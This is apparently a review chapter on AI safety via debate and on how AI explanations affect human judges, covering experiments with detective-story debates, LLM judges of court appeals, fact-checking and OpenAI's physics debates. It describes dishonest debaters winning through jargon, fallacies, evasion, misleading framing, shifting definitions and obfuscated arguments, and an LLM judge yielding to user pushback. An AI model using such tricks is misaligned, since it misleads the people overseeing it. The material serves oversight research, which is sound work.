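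The second experiment gave 106 freelancers much more time. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks, saw GPT-4's answer to each and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received research suggestions from GPT-4 on how to check its answer. They were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, so neither group improved on the model. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong and judged only 39% of those suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

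After their research, people were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

For a single person this can be reasonable. Suppose she gives the model's answer a 75% chance of being right, and her search would expose a wrong answer 30% of the time. If she finds nothing, she should raise her estimate to

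0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7) ≈ 81%.

But across all the wrong answers, 30% of such searches would bring the estimate down to zero, so the average should fall to about 57%. In the experiment the average rose, so people gave too much weight to evidence that seemed to support the answer, or too little to evidence against it. Confirmation bias would explain this, but so would the difficulty of understanding evidence in surgery or contract law without training.

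The researchers knew of no published test in which human judges did better with a method such as debate than with open consultancy from a leading model. The experiments by Rahman's and Carro's groups don't provide such a test, because their advisers were assigned the answers they defended.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The best-supported remedy is to make people consider the case for the other answer. Psychologists reported in 1984 that this can reduce confirmation bias, and the experiments with COVID-19 claims, technologies and exam questions all suggest the same. However, it mainly keeps people from following a mistaken adviser, and it helps much less when they are already confident in a wrong answer.

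Collecting separate votes is promising but less well tested, because Carro and colleagues only put the judges into groups afterwards. It also depends on the judges having different beliefs. When most members of a group had started with the wrong general belief, the group was right only 44.4% of the time after the debate, even with weighted voting. Recchia and colleagues offered some participants a bonus for good questioning, but it made no measurable difference.

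Showing AI judges every debate with the arguments in both orders is an easy way to reveal a preference for the first argument. Using a mix of models as judges may also help. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% when they discussed a debate, while panels of identical copies did not improve. However, the mixed panels also had varied instructions about their judges' backgrounds, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped.

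All of these remedies address beliefs that judges already hold. A debater can also exploit how judges read, for instance by using jargon or making arguments very long. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tests this on human judges.

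## Detective stories and court appeals in which argument skill sways the judge

A skilled debater can sometimes persuade a judge who has no prior opinion by arguing more impressively, whether or not the debater's answer is right. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Gefei Liu and colleagues at Brown University measured this effect in people judging debates about detective stories. Two Irish researchers measured something similar in AI judges deciding real court appeals.

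### One culprit, one innocent suspect and four styles

Liu and colleagues used four short stories with known culprits. In "The Diamond Necklace", a necklace disappears during a cocktail party. One AI debater accuses the culprit, a guest named Fiona Duncan, and the other accuses Colonel Barrow, the innocent guest whom the story's readers had suspected most. Each debater recounts the events, argues for its accusation and then rebuts the other side. Debaters may interpret the story's facts but not invent any, and the judge sees only the debate.

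The researchers generated one plain debate for each story, then rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttal in one of four styles. The anchoring style starts with one reason and keeps returning to it. The fallacy style uses faulty reasoning, such as treating two explanations as the only possible ones. The jargon style puts ordinary facts into legal or technical language. The length style adds another supporting reason. With two versions of each style for each side, there were 17 debates per story and 68 in all. The analysis covers 369 people, who each judged one debate and earned a small bonus if they picked the real culprit.

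Giving every style to both sides separates a style's persuasive effect from the effect of being right. Suppose only the debaters accusing innocent suspects had used jargon, and accuracy had fallen. The jargon might have won judges over, or it might have made the debates so hard to follow that more people guessed. Confusion would push verdicts towards 50% whichever side used the jargon. Persuasion would move verdicts towards the side using it, so accuracy would rise when that side was right and fall when it was wrong.

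### How far the verdicts moved

| Debate | Judges | Chose the first speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker used a style | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker used a style | 149 | 49.7% |

The average shift towards the styled side is half the difference between the last two rows, or 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The interval doesn't account for all the debates coming from only four stories, so the effect in other stories is less certain than the interval suggests.

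A style may also help second speakers more than first speakers. Second speakers won 50.3% of the time with a style and 29.2% without, while first speakers won slightly less often with one. Since only 72 people judged plain debates, chance may explain part of this difference.

The estimated shift was 11.1 points for length, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. About 75 people judged each style, too few to show that any single style works or that one works better than another.

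Judges picked the culprit about half the time in both the plain and the styled debates. The styles left average accuracy unchanged because they helped each side equally often. They can still do harm, because a debater rewarded for winning would learn to use them whichever answer it was defending.

The 8.6-point figure comes from jargon and fallacies that had already swayed at least one AI judge. Before showing a styled debate to people, the researchers tested it on six AI judges. They kept it only if at least one judge switched to the styled side, compared with its verdict on the plain debate, and none switched away. Otherwise they generated it again. The figure therefore probably overstates the effect of a typical attempt. It may be a fair guide to debaters that select their speeches in a similar way, as Khan and colleagues' debaters did.

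The opponents in Liu's debates also could not expose the other side's tricks, which is an opponent's main job in a debate. The researchers left their speeches exactly as they were in the plain debate, so no debater could say that the other had committed a fallacy or hidden a weak point behind jargon. The experiment is good evidence that merely hearing the other side's case does not protect a judge from style, but it did not test whether a direct reply to the trick would.

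### What the judges noticed

After giving their verdicts, 55% of the people who had read a styled debate reported noticing biased arguing, but so did 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 30% identified the styled side, and 11% identified the style. People who identified the side had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Noticing the style may have protected them, or some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Those who identified the side were no better than the others at finding the culprit.

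Confidence was no guide either. The judges who gave the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time.

Many participants also explained their verdicts. One person sided against Colonel Barrow, finding the case against him more persuasive because it highlighted his "baggy suit with large pockets". The dents that Fiona's pointed heels had left in the carpet were a better clue. This person did not mention that the side accusing Barrow had used the length style. Someone judging another story admitted to identifying with a suspect's reserved manner, and chose wrongly.

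In the necklace story, 29 of the 34 people who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons. But in a story about a missing quarterback, the people who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest, so relying on it may not work as a general rule for judges. Across the styled debates, 69% of the people who cited physical evidence sided with the styled debater. People can therefore give a sensible reason for a verdict that style influenced, and their explanations of their own decisions can be as incomplete as a model's.

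People who based their verdict on an inconsistency seemed harder to sway. Only 2 of 8 sided with the styled debater, compared with 119 of the 188 others. If inconsistency made no difference, a result at least this low would occur about 4% of the time. But the researchers had sorted the explanations into eight categories, and one of the eight could easily stand out by luck. The sample was also small. If two more of the eight people had sided with the styled debater, the share would have been 50%. All eight were also judging the quarterback story, on which people did best. The result justifies little more than running an experiment in which some judges are told to look for inconsistencies.

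### Appeals that divided the court

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) extends their conference paper *Persuadability and LLMs as Legal Decision Tools*. Suttle and Lillis took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented. They reasoned that a case on which experienced judges disagreed has no uncontroversial right answer, and that argument should matter most in such cases.

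Four language models acted as advocates, each writing arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. The researchers then drew one argument for each side at random, always from different advocates, and asked an AI judge to decide. They repeated this 24,000 times with 20 judge set-ups, some of which were the same model with more or less time to reason. The advocates wrote only opening statements and never saw each other's arguments.

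Because each advocate appeared at random on either side, a judge who paid no attention to the arguments would let each one win about half its cases. The researchers measured how far a judge departs from this for a pair of advocates as

|*m*₁ − *m*₂| ÷ 2*n*,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two advocates' wins and *n* is the number of cases between them. If one advocate wins 75 cases out of 100, the result is 0.25.

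Averaged over all pairs, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate, GPT-5.1, faced the weakest, GPT-4o, the range was 63% to over 90%. The lowest averages slightly exaggerate the effect, because the stronger advocate is defined as whichever won more often before a given judge. With about 100 cases per pair, even a judge who decided at random would appear to favour the "stronger" advocate about 54% of the time. This bias is far too small to explain the larger gaps.

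A judge can also score low on this measure because it cannot tell good arguments from bad. OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano, set to minimal reasoning, was among the judges least affected by who argued, but it changed 58% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two sides. It also abandoned its initial answer about four times in five after reading only an argument for the other side. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed to judge much more independently. It changed 11% of its verdicts after the swap and abandoned its initial answer about one time in ten.

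Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 11% to 18% of cases when it reread the facts alongside one argument against that verdict. When a user presented the same argument as a reply to the verdict, the model changed its verdict in 55% to 66% of cases. Suttle and Lillis attribute the higher rate to the model's tendency to agree with users. A second advocate can prevent this, because the judge then has no single user to agree with.

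### Should a judge resist a better argument?

Defenders of debate can reply that better arguments are supposed to sway judges. Suttle says in The Irish Times' *AI ‘judges’ can be ‘very persuadable’, study finds* (2026) that there would otherwise be no point in letting the parties argue. An advocate who finds a decisive precedent that the opponent missed ought to win more often.

Some of the persuasion in the appeals seems to have come from the law and not only from the wording. The researchers had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against a copy of itself, and also gave one copy a summary of the arguments from the real case. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight comparisons, though usually by a small margin. The summary helped GPT-4o more than GPT-5.1, as one would expect if GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, had been missing good points.

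As a human check, two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments, but they agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges did. The AI judges consistently ranked GPT-4o last, but neither graduate did. The AI judges were probably reacting to something the graduates did not value. These cases have no agreed answers, so nobody can check whether this led to better decisions.

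The reply is weaker against the detective study. Jargon and fallacies add no evidence, so a judge has no good reason to be moved by them. But the longer arguments in this experiment added a second relevant reason with supporting facts, and a judge who gave that reason some weight was not necessarily making a mistake. The effect of length, the largest of the four estimated, may therefore be partly legitimate.

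Even a judge who responds only to substance can treat a party unfairly. Suppose CK, the customer refused a phone contract in Austria, has a good case but her advocate misses the best point. The judge may rule sensibly on the arguments presented and still reach the wrong result. In *Judge Dread?*, Suttle (2026) worries that persuadable AI judges would favour whoever can afford the best advocate. Human courts have this problem too, and he adds that nobody knows whether AI judges are worse, because finding out would require experiments on real judges.

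### Would equal debaters cancel each other out?

Debate was originally planned with a single model playing both sides, so both debaters could use the same rhetorical tricks, and unequal skill need not be a problem. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* expresses the hope that misleading the judge will be a losing strategy as long as the debaters are reasonably well matched.

The Elo scale, which chess players use to rate skill and which Khan and colleagues applied to debaters, makes the reasoning clear. Let *a* be the advantage of defending the true answer and *s* the honest debater's lead in general skill, both in rating points. The honest debater's chance of winning is

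1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(*a* + *s*)/400)).

If truth gives a 100-point advantage and the debaters are equally skilled, the honest one wins 64% of the time. If the liar is 200 points more skilled, this falls to 36%. Matching the debaters' skill removes the skill gap but doesn't give truth an advantage. If truth has no advantage, the judge will pick the honest one of two equally skilled debaters only 50% of the time.

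Khan and colleagues' story debates are the best evidence that *a* can be positive. In a tournament among 20 AI debaters, each was more persuasive when it defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. All the debaters could rely on quotations that had been checked.

The appeals add little support. The gap was usually smallest between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which were about equally persuasive. This doesn't show that the right side won, and it is almost true by definition, since advocates count as equally persuasive when they win equally often.

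Liu and colleagues never gave both debaters a style in the same debate, so they did not test whether two equally manipulative debaters cancel each other out. Their plain debates come closer to testing how well judges do when neither side has a rhetorical advantage, because the same procedure produced both sides' speeches. Judges in those debates were right only 51% of the time. This is a rough estimate, with only 72 judges and four stories, but removing the tricks did not make the culprit easier to identify. The debater arguing for the real culprit seems to have had little advantage even in plain debates.

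Rhetorical tricks may help one debater more than the other, even when both are copies of the same model. A false accusation can rest on one vivid detail, such as a coat with large pockets, while the true one requires the judge to follow a dull inference about carpet marks. Repeating the vivid detail would then help the liar more than repeating the inference would help the honest debater, though neither study measured this.

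Speaking order may also affect the judge's decision, even when the debaters are equally skilled. Liu and colleagues report that people were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. They attribute the difference to speaking order, but the culprit's accuser always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so the stories in which the accuser spoke first may have been easier. Suttle and Lillis provide better evidence because they reversed the order within the same cases. Eight of their 20 judge set-ups showed a consistent preference, three for the side presented first and five for the side presented second. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, the second speaker had the advantage.

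A company could largely remove differences in skill by having copies of one model argue both sides of a disputed decision. It could also show half of a panel of judges the arguments in one order and the other half the reverse order. But a customer who has to bring her own AI advocate may face a stronger one on the company's side. In that case, Suttle and Lillis's widest skill gaps are a better guide than a debate between copies.

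## Explanations for one side and for both sides, tested on readers

A company that refuses a customer is more likely to send her a written explanation than to stage a debate. It could also send her the case for the opposite decision, with neither side replying to the other. Researchers have tested both one-sided and two-sided explanations on readers. The most informative tests separate cases where the AI system was right from cases where it was wrong.

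### Checking claims with ChatGPT

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online workers whether factual claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool readers, and half were false. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Each worker judged 20 claims with no time limit.

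The workers were in five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims, and a second also saw the ten most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia. A third read a short explanation in which ChatGPT, then running OpenAI's GPT-3.5, gave its verdict and reasons. A fourth read two paragraphs by ChatGPT, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The fifth saw both the Wikipedia paragraphs and the one-sided explanation. ChatGPT based all its explanations on the same Wikipedia paragraphs, and its one-sided explanations gave the right verdict 78% of the time.

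| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both answers | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

Over all the claims, people were right 74% of the time with the one-sided explanation, 73% with Wikipedia and 59% with no help. They took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the Wikipedia paragraphs. When ChatGPT was wrong, however, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, and many wrote that the explanation had looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia.

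Readers would have been right slightly more often if they had accepted every verdict. When they rejected a correct verdict, they had usually guessed or relied on their own knowledge. One person remembered a tour of Alcatraz and wrongly accepted a claim about the prison's music room.

When readers caught a wrong explanation, about 41% of the time it was because the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected a claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then said he died in a Massachusetts town and was buried in a New York cemetery. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would make their wrong explanations harder to catch.

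*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a larger experiment that supports the same conclusion. In it, 308 people answered difficult questions with help from a fictitious AI model. Explanations made them rely more on its answers, whether right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained an inconsistency. Citing sources was most useful, because it raised reliance on right answers and lowered it on wrong ones.

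Explanations don't always increase overreliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong AI advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations improved people's overall use of the advice by two to four percentage points. Since they didn't help people notice errors, this gain must have come from people accepting correct advice more often.

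### Adding the case for the other answer

When ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, readers who saw arguments for both answers were right 56% of the time, compared with 35% for readers who saw the one-sided explanation. When the verdict was right, readers who saw both sides were right less often, 73% compared with 87%. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. Kenton and colleagues found the same trade-off when they compared debate with a single adviser who was usually right.

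Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. If this share is *q*, readers of the one-sided explanation will be right with probability

0.87*q* + 0.35(1 − *q*),

and readers of both arguments with probability

0.73*q* + 0.56(1 − *q*).

One-sided and two-sided explanations produce equally many correct verdicts when *q*, the share of cases the model gets right, is 0.6. Above that, the one-sided explanation produces more. At ChatGPT's accuracy of 78%, readers would reach the correct verdict about 76% of the time with the one-sided explanation and about 69% with both arguments. Reading both arguments would still be the better choice if following a wrong verdict from the model did more than about 2.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. This calculation assumes that readers would respond the same way to a more accurate model, which they might not.

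Si and colleagues compare the two-sided version to a one-turn debate. Unlike later debate experiments, it had no replies or software-checked quotations. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in wins. ChatGPT's argument for the claim repeated that he was third, and its argument against put him fifth. A reader who doesn't know baseball cannot tell from the two paragraphs which is true. An opponent allowed to reply could have quoted the Wikipedia sentence that gives his rank.

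In their written comments, readers most often said that they had chosen the more convincing paragraph. About 27% of the time, they noticed that both paragraphs supported the same answer. ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue for the answer it had to defend, which revealed the correct answer. Current models can defend almost any position, so readers can no longer rely on this clue.

Even with that clue, people who read both arguments did no better than people who read the Wikipedia paragraphs. Parrish's and Recchia's groups also found no clear gain in accuracy from showing people arguments for both answers.

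### A second model that disagrees

ChatGPT wrote both arguments on request, so readers could not treat an argument against its verdict as evidence that the verdict was wrong. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) instead used a second model that had reached a different answer on its own. Participants had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones written by people who had seen only the hotel's name and website.

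The main model classified about 87% of such reviews correctly and the second model about 79%. The researchers chose 20 reviews on which the two models disagreed, and the main model was wrong about eight of them. Each explanation highlighted the words in the review that had counted most towards the model's answer.

The experiment had 178 participants in four groups, all of whom saw the main model's answer. The first group saw nothing else, and the second also saw the words supporting that answer. The third saw those words as well, plus the second model's answer and the words supporting it. The fourth saw the words that the main model had counted on each side.

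People who saw the second model's dissent accepted significantly fewer of the eight wrong answers than people who saw only the main model's explanation. They also accepted fewer than people who saw evidence on both sides from the main model alone. Learning that another model disagreed therefore seems to have helped people reject wrong answers more than seeing a balanced list of evidence did.

Reingold and colleagues report that dissent reduced overreliance without significantly reducing accuracy. The main model judged about 60% of these reviews correctly, and a separate group of people with no help judged about 61% correctly, so people could ignore the model with little loss of accuracy. The result is therefore weaker support for dissent than it seems. If people rejected more of the model's wrong answers and their accuracy stayed the same, they must also have rejected more of its right answers.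 Those who saw the dissent agreed with the main model about as often as people who had never seen its answers. One of them said they would "consult the AI briefly, but then go with my own determination". Dissent seems to have made people rely more on their own judgement without improving it.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* compared a single combined answer from an AI with advice split by the type of data behind it, so that the parts could conflict. People overrode wrong advice less often when it was split, which is a reason for caution about showing them disagreement.

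Reingold and colleagues also showed how to create a model that disagrees with the original on a chosen case. They retrained a neural network on one review, labeled with the opposite answer, until its prediction changed. This took no more than 20 steps for nearly 80% of the reviews, and the network remained about 88% accurate overall. A lender could probably use a similar method to show most refused applicants an explanation from a model that would have approved them.

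Such an argument might help an applicant see what to contest, but its existence would not suggest that the refusal was wrong. Disagreement is more informative when nobody has forced it. The main model misjudged about 12% of the test reviews overall, but the researchers' figures imply that it was wrong on roughly 40–55% of those where an ordinary second model disagreed. When they pushed the second model hardest to disagree, that share fell to 26–32%. In a debate with assigned positions, somebody always disagrees, so the judge can learn only from how well each case stands up to challenge.

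### Trust without understanding

All these experiments compared people's answers with known facts. Asking readers for their opinions of an explanation can lead to very different conclusions. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes a study in which 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation.

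On a seven-point scale, explanations raised people's confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22, and their emotional confidence in it from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 when they were told how the AI worked, and 4.33 when its recommendation was explained. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

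Courts have good reason to care whether people feel respected, but UCD Smurfit School reports no test of whether the participants understood the explanations. An explanation that improved their understanding should make people less willing to appeal against sound rulings and more willing to appeal against unsound ones. A fall in the average intention to appeal does not show this. The EU's right to an explanation exists so that people can contest decisions, and an explanation that soothed CK into dropping a good complaint about her phone contract would defeat that purpose, even if she liked it.

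In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a language model described in words the charts that common explanation tools produce. These descriptions raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and their ratings of trust by 0.26. Ratings rose more among people with less experience of such tools, who were probably also the least able to tell if a description was wrong.

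Such ratings are unreliable because people easily overestimate what they understand. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People feel they know how a zip or a bicycle works until they have to explain it in detail, and then they become much less confident. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) relates this to work by Michael Chromik and colleagues, whose participants felt they understood an AI system after reading explanations of it but predicted its decisions on new cases poorly. Asking a refused applicant to explain the decision in her own words would be an easy way to check whether she understands it as well as she thinks.

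In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors. Readers were more confident in an answer with even a short explanation than in one with only a statement of how sure the model was. Opening an explanation with "I am not sure" lowered their confidence. An honest statement of doubt might therefore protect readers from overconfidence better than a longer explanation would.

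That depends on whether the model is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people who saw a model's answer became 5.6 to 7 percentage points more accurate, but their confidence rose far more than this gain justified. Showing them the model's confidence as well did not significantly improve their accuracy and made them even more overconfident.

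In the fact-checking experiment, people were less confident after reading ChatGPT's explanations than after reading Wikipedia, whether their answers were right or wrong. But they were too confident in their wrong answers whatever they had read.

### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

Most research on explainable AI does not test whether the explanations help people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) identified 18,254 papers on the subject. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with phrases such as "user evaluation" that suggested a test on people. The researchers read those papers and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, included one.

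This figure is probably too low, because a paper that describes a user study only in its main text would not be among the 253. Suh and colleagues reply that even if they had missed nine out of ten such papers, the share would be only 7%. But they also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five had tested explanations on users. The proportion depends on which papers are counted, but in both reviews most papers did not test their explanations on people.

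Many of the 128 tests were also weak. Some only asked people whether they found the method explainable, but people can think they understand something when they don't. Others compared the method with a plainly bad alternative, such as one with grammatical errors. Thirteen papers did not say how many people took part. The debate experiments with human judges are much more informative, because most of them scored people's verdicts against known answers.

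### Evidence without a recommendation

If people follow an AI system's recommendations too readily, the system could stop making recommendations. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, introduces this idea with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and defends the advice. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives you evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise, but never tells you what to choose. Miller thinks most AI systems that advise people behave like Bluster and should behave more like Prudence. He calls Prudence's approach evaluative AI.

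His main example is a tool for diagnosing skin cancer. It picks out three plausible conditions from seven possible ones, and the doctor chooses one to examine, say basal cell carcinoma. The tool then lists the evidence for and against that diagnosis. The lesion's colour, position on the back, scarring and occasional bleeding count for it, while the asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can examine the other two conditions in the same way before deciding.

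Miller argues that a recommendation makes people fixate on one option, whereas experts naturally form a hypothesis and test it. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did little better. The trainees who did best jumped to a conclusion and then searched for evidence against it.

When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster. This is another measure of approval, and it may not predict what people would choose at work. Miller notes that an earlier method, which made people think before they saw a recommendation, reduced overreliance but was the method users liked least. He also warns that evaluative AI demands more effort and recommends it for important, infrequent decisions that people have time to consider. It would therefore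 suit a clerk reviewing CK's complaint better than an operator processing thousands of phone contracts.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on 302 people who had to judge whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The system measured how strongly each feature *x* of a house, such as its age or location, supported an answer *h*:

weight of evidence = log[*P*(*x* given *h*) ÷ *P*(*x* given not *h*)].

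Suppose 60% of high-priced houses are in the best locations, compared with 20% of other houses. Being in such a location then has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of a high price. A negative weight counts against the answer.

One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence about it. A second saw the same evidence, but not the recommendation or which price the evidence was about. The third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, but no recommendation.

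| | Recommendation and its evidence | Same evidence, recommendation hidden | Evidence on every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Hiding the recommendation seems to account for nearly all of the fall in agreement with wrong answers, since the second and third groups hardly differed on this measure. But evidence about the alternatives let people recover many of the right answers that the second group missed. The third group took no longer than the others. The researchers had chosen the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them. With a system that is usually right, the extra rejections of correct answers would matter more.

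For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one, but the true price was high. Every participant who saw this evidence chose medium. The evidence came from the same model that would have made the recommendation, so withholding the recommendation did not remove the model's mistake.

In a later study, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a given theme linked some of the 16 words in a puzzle. The AI assistance was right 70% of the time. People's accuracy did not differ significantly between exploring evidence without a recommendation and receiving only a recommendation, but exploring evidence took longer, an average of 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9.

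The researchers also measured how much evidence people needed before they would say that the theme was present. If *H* is the share of real themes that a person accepts and *F* the share of false themes, the threshold is

*c* = −½[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)],

where *Z* converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. A person with no leaning towards yes or no has a *c* of 0. Someone who accepts half of the real themes and 5% of the false ones has a *c* of about 0.8, which means a strong leaning towards no.

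Recommendations lowered the threshold by 0.19 compared with no help, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. The estimate for evidence without a recommendation was 0.09, not significantly different from zero. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias. If the question were whether a suspect is guilty, the shift would mean more false accusations and fewer missed culprits, even if overall accuracy stayed the same. People without help were very reluctant to say yes, with an estimated *c* of 1.16. The recommendations moved them closer to neutral, so it is not clear that their judgment got worse.

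### Compared with a debate that ends in a verdict

A person who judges a debate makes the decision herself, so in this respect debate is closer to Prudence than to Bluster. But each debater behaves like Bluster, defending a fixed answer with whatever arguments will persuade the judge. A list of weights leaves less room for jargon or repetition than a debater's argument does. Miller's tool also lets the doctor examine a third diagnosis that neither debater would have defended.

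The weakness of Miller's approach is that one system supplies all the evidence and nobody has an incentive to find what it missed. For the house that everyone got wrong, a debater assigned to argue for a high price would have had a reason to look for a feature outside the system's list, but could have found one only with access to more information about the house. Neither Le's group nor Benk's tested debate, so their results do not show which approach would catch more errors.

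If an AI judges the debate and a person receives its verdict, she again has a recommendation with an explanation attached, in this case the transcript. This arrangement lowered people's threshold most in Benk and Miller's experiment. To avoid it, a company could withhold the AI judge's verdict until she had read the debate and given her own. It could also let her name the hypothesis first and then have two debaters argue for and against it, which would keep Prudence's questions and add an opponent to check the answers.

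## Arguments too long for anyone to check

The judges in the experiments so far could read everything the debaters wrote. If a decision rests on thousands of steps of reasoning, nobody can read them all, so a debate has to lead the judge to the few that matter. In 2019 and 2020, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI had people debate hard problems, with non-experts as judges, to find out whether debate would do this.

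The problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but confuse most people. In one, the reader must work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same.) The judges lacked the debaters' understanding of physics, rather than just access to a hidden text. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. They changed the rules and tried again whenever a dishonest debater found a way to win, so the work produced a list of tricks and remedies rather than a success rate.

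### Evasion, framing and shifting definitions

At first the debaters wrote whatever they liked, in turns of up to 350 characters. These debates were unreliable even with able judges who spent about an hour on them. A dishonest debater who faced an awkward question would claim not to understand it and ask another, and the judge would lose track of which objections had been answered.

A more careful judge might not have done better. Barnes explained in a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP that someone who hears two physicists accuse each other of a mistake, in a problem she doesn't understand, cannot tell which accusation to pursue.

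Dishonest debaters also won by dividing up the problem in a misleading way, then making claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. If the honest debater spent the debate attacking this framing, the judge never heard a better one.

The hardest trick to stop was changing the meaning of a term. In a debate about an iceberg floating in a tub, one debater argued that water would spill over because the iceberg displaced more water once the air inside it escaped. The claim about displacement was true only if "the iceberg" meant the ice without the air, but it implied a spill only if the term included the air. The debater switched between the two meanings depending on which part of the argument was under attack.

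### Questioning a copy of the debater

The researchers replaced free text with rounds. Both debaters state an answer and their supporting claims at the same time, so neither sets the terms of the debate. Each then objects to the other's claims, and one disputed claim becomes the subject of the next round. This continues until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle. A debater can also counter misleading framing by arguing that the opponent's claims, even if all true, don't support the answer.

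A debater loses a few points each time it chooses which claim to pursue. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can accept this loss, because reaching the mistake wins the debate. A liar who keeps steering the debate will lose points repeatedly without finding a mistake.

Cross-examination deals with debaters who shift their definitions. Suppose Bob claims that there are five prime numbers between 0 and 10, when there are four. He says that three lie between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If Alice challenges the first count, he lists 2, 3 and 5, and if she challenges the second, he lists 5 and 7. He has counted 5 twice, but a judge who examines only one of the counts will not notice.

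Under the new rule, Alice may question a copy of Bob saved at the moment he made the claims. She asks whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. The copy can't tell which claim she is attacking, so it cannot choose the convenient meaning. If it answers no, 7 is the only prime in the range, and Bob's claim that there are two is false. If it answers yes, Alice can show that Bob's addition counts 5 twice. If several copies give different answers, she shows the judge the contradiction.

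Barnes told Filan that she had first wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need, but there were far too many. The idea of questioning an earlier version of a debater came from a conversation with Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar device in complexity theory. Nobody can copy a person, so when an answer surprised the opponent, the human debaters went back to where the disputed term first appeared and replayed the debate from there. A developer can easily question an earlier version of a language model by restoring the conversation to that point.

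### A proof with 100 steps and one error

These rules help a debater who knows where the opponent's mistake is, but not one who knows only that there is a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano used the term "obfuscated argument" for a long argument with such a hidden flaw.

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with a proof of 100 steps, exactly one of which is wrong. Bob knows that the conclusion is false, perhaps because he has a separate argument against it, but neither he nor Alice can tell which step is wrong. To both of them, each step looks 99% likely to be sound. Bob has to pick a step to dispute. In 99 debates out of 100 he will pick a sound one, and Alice will win when the judge examines it.

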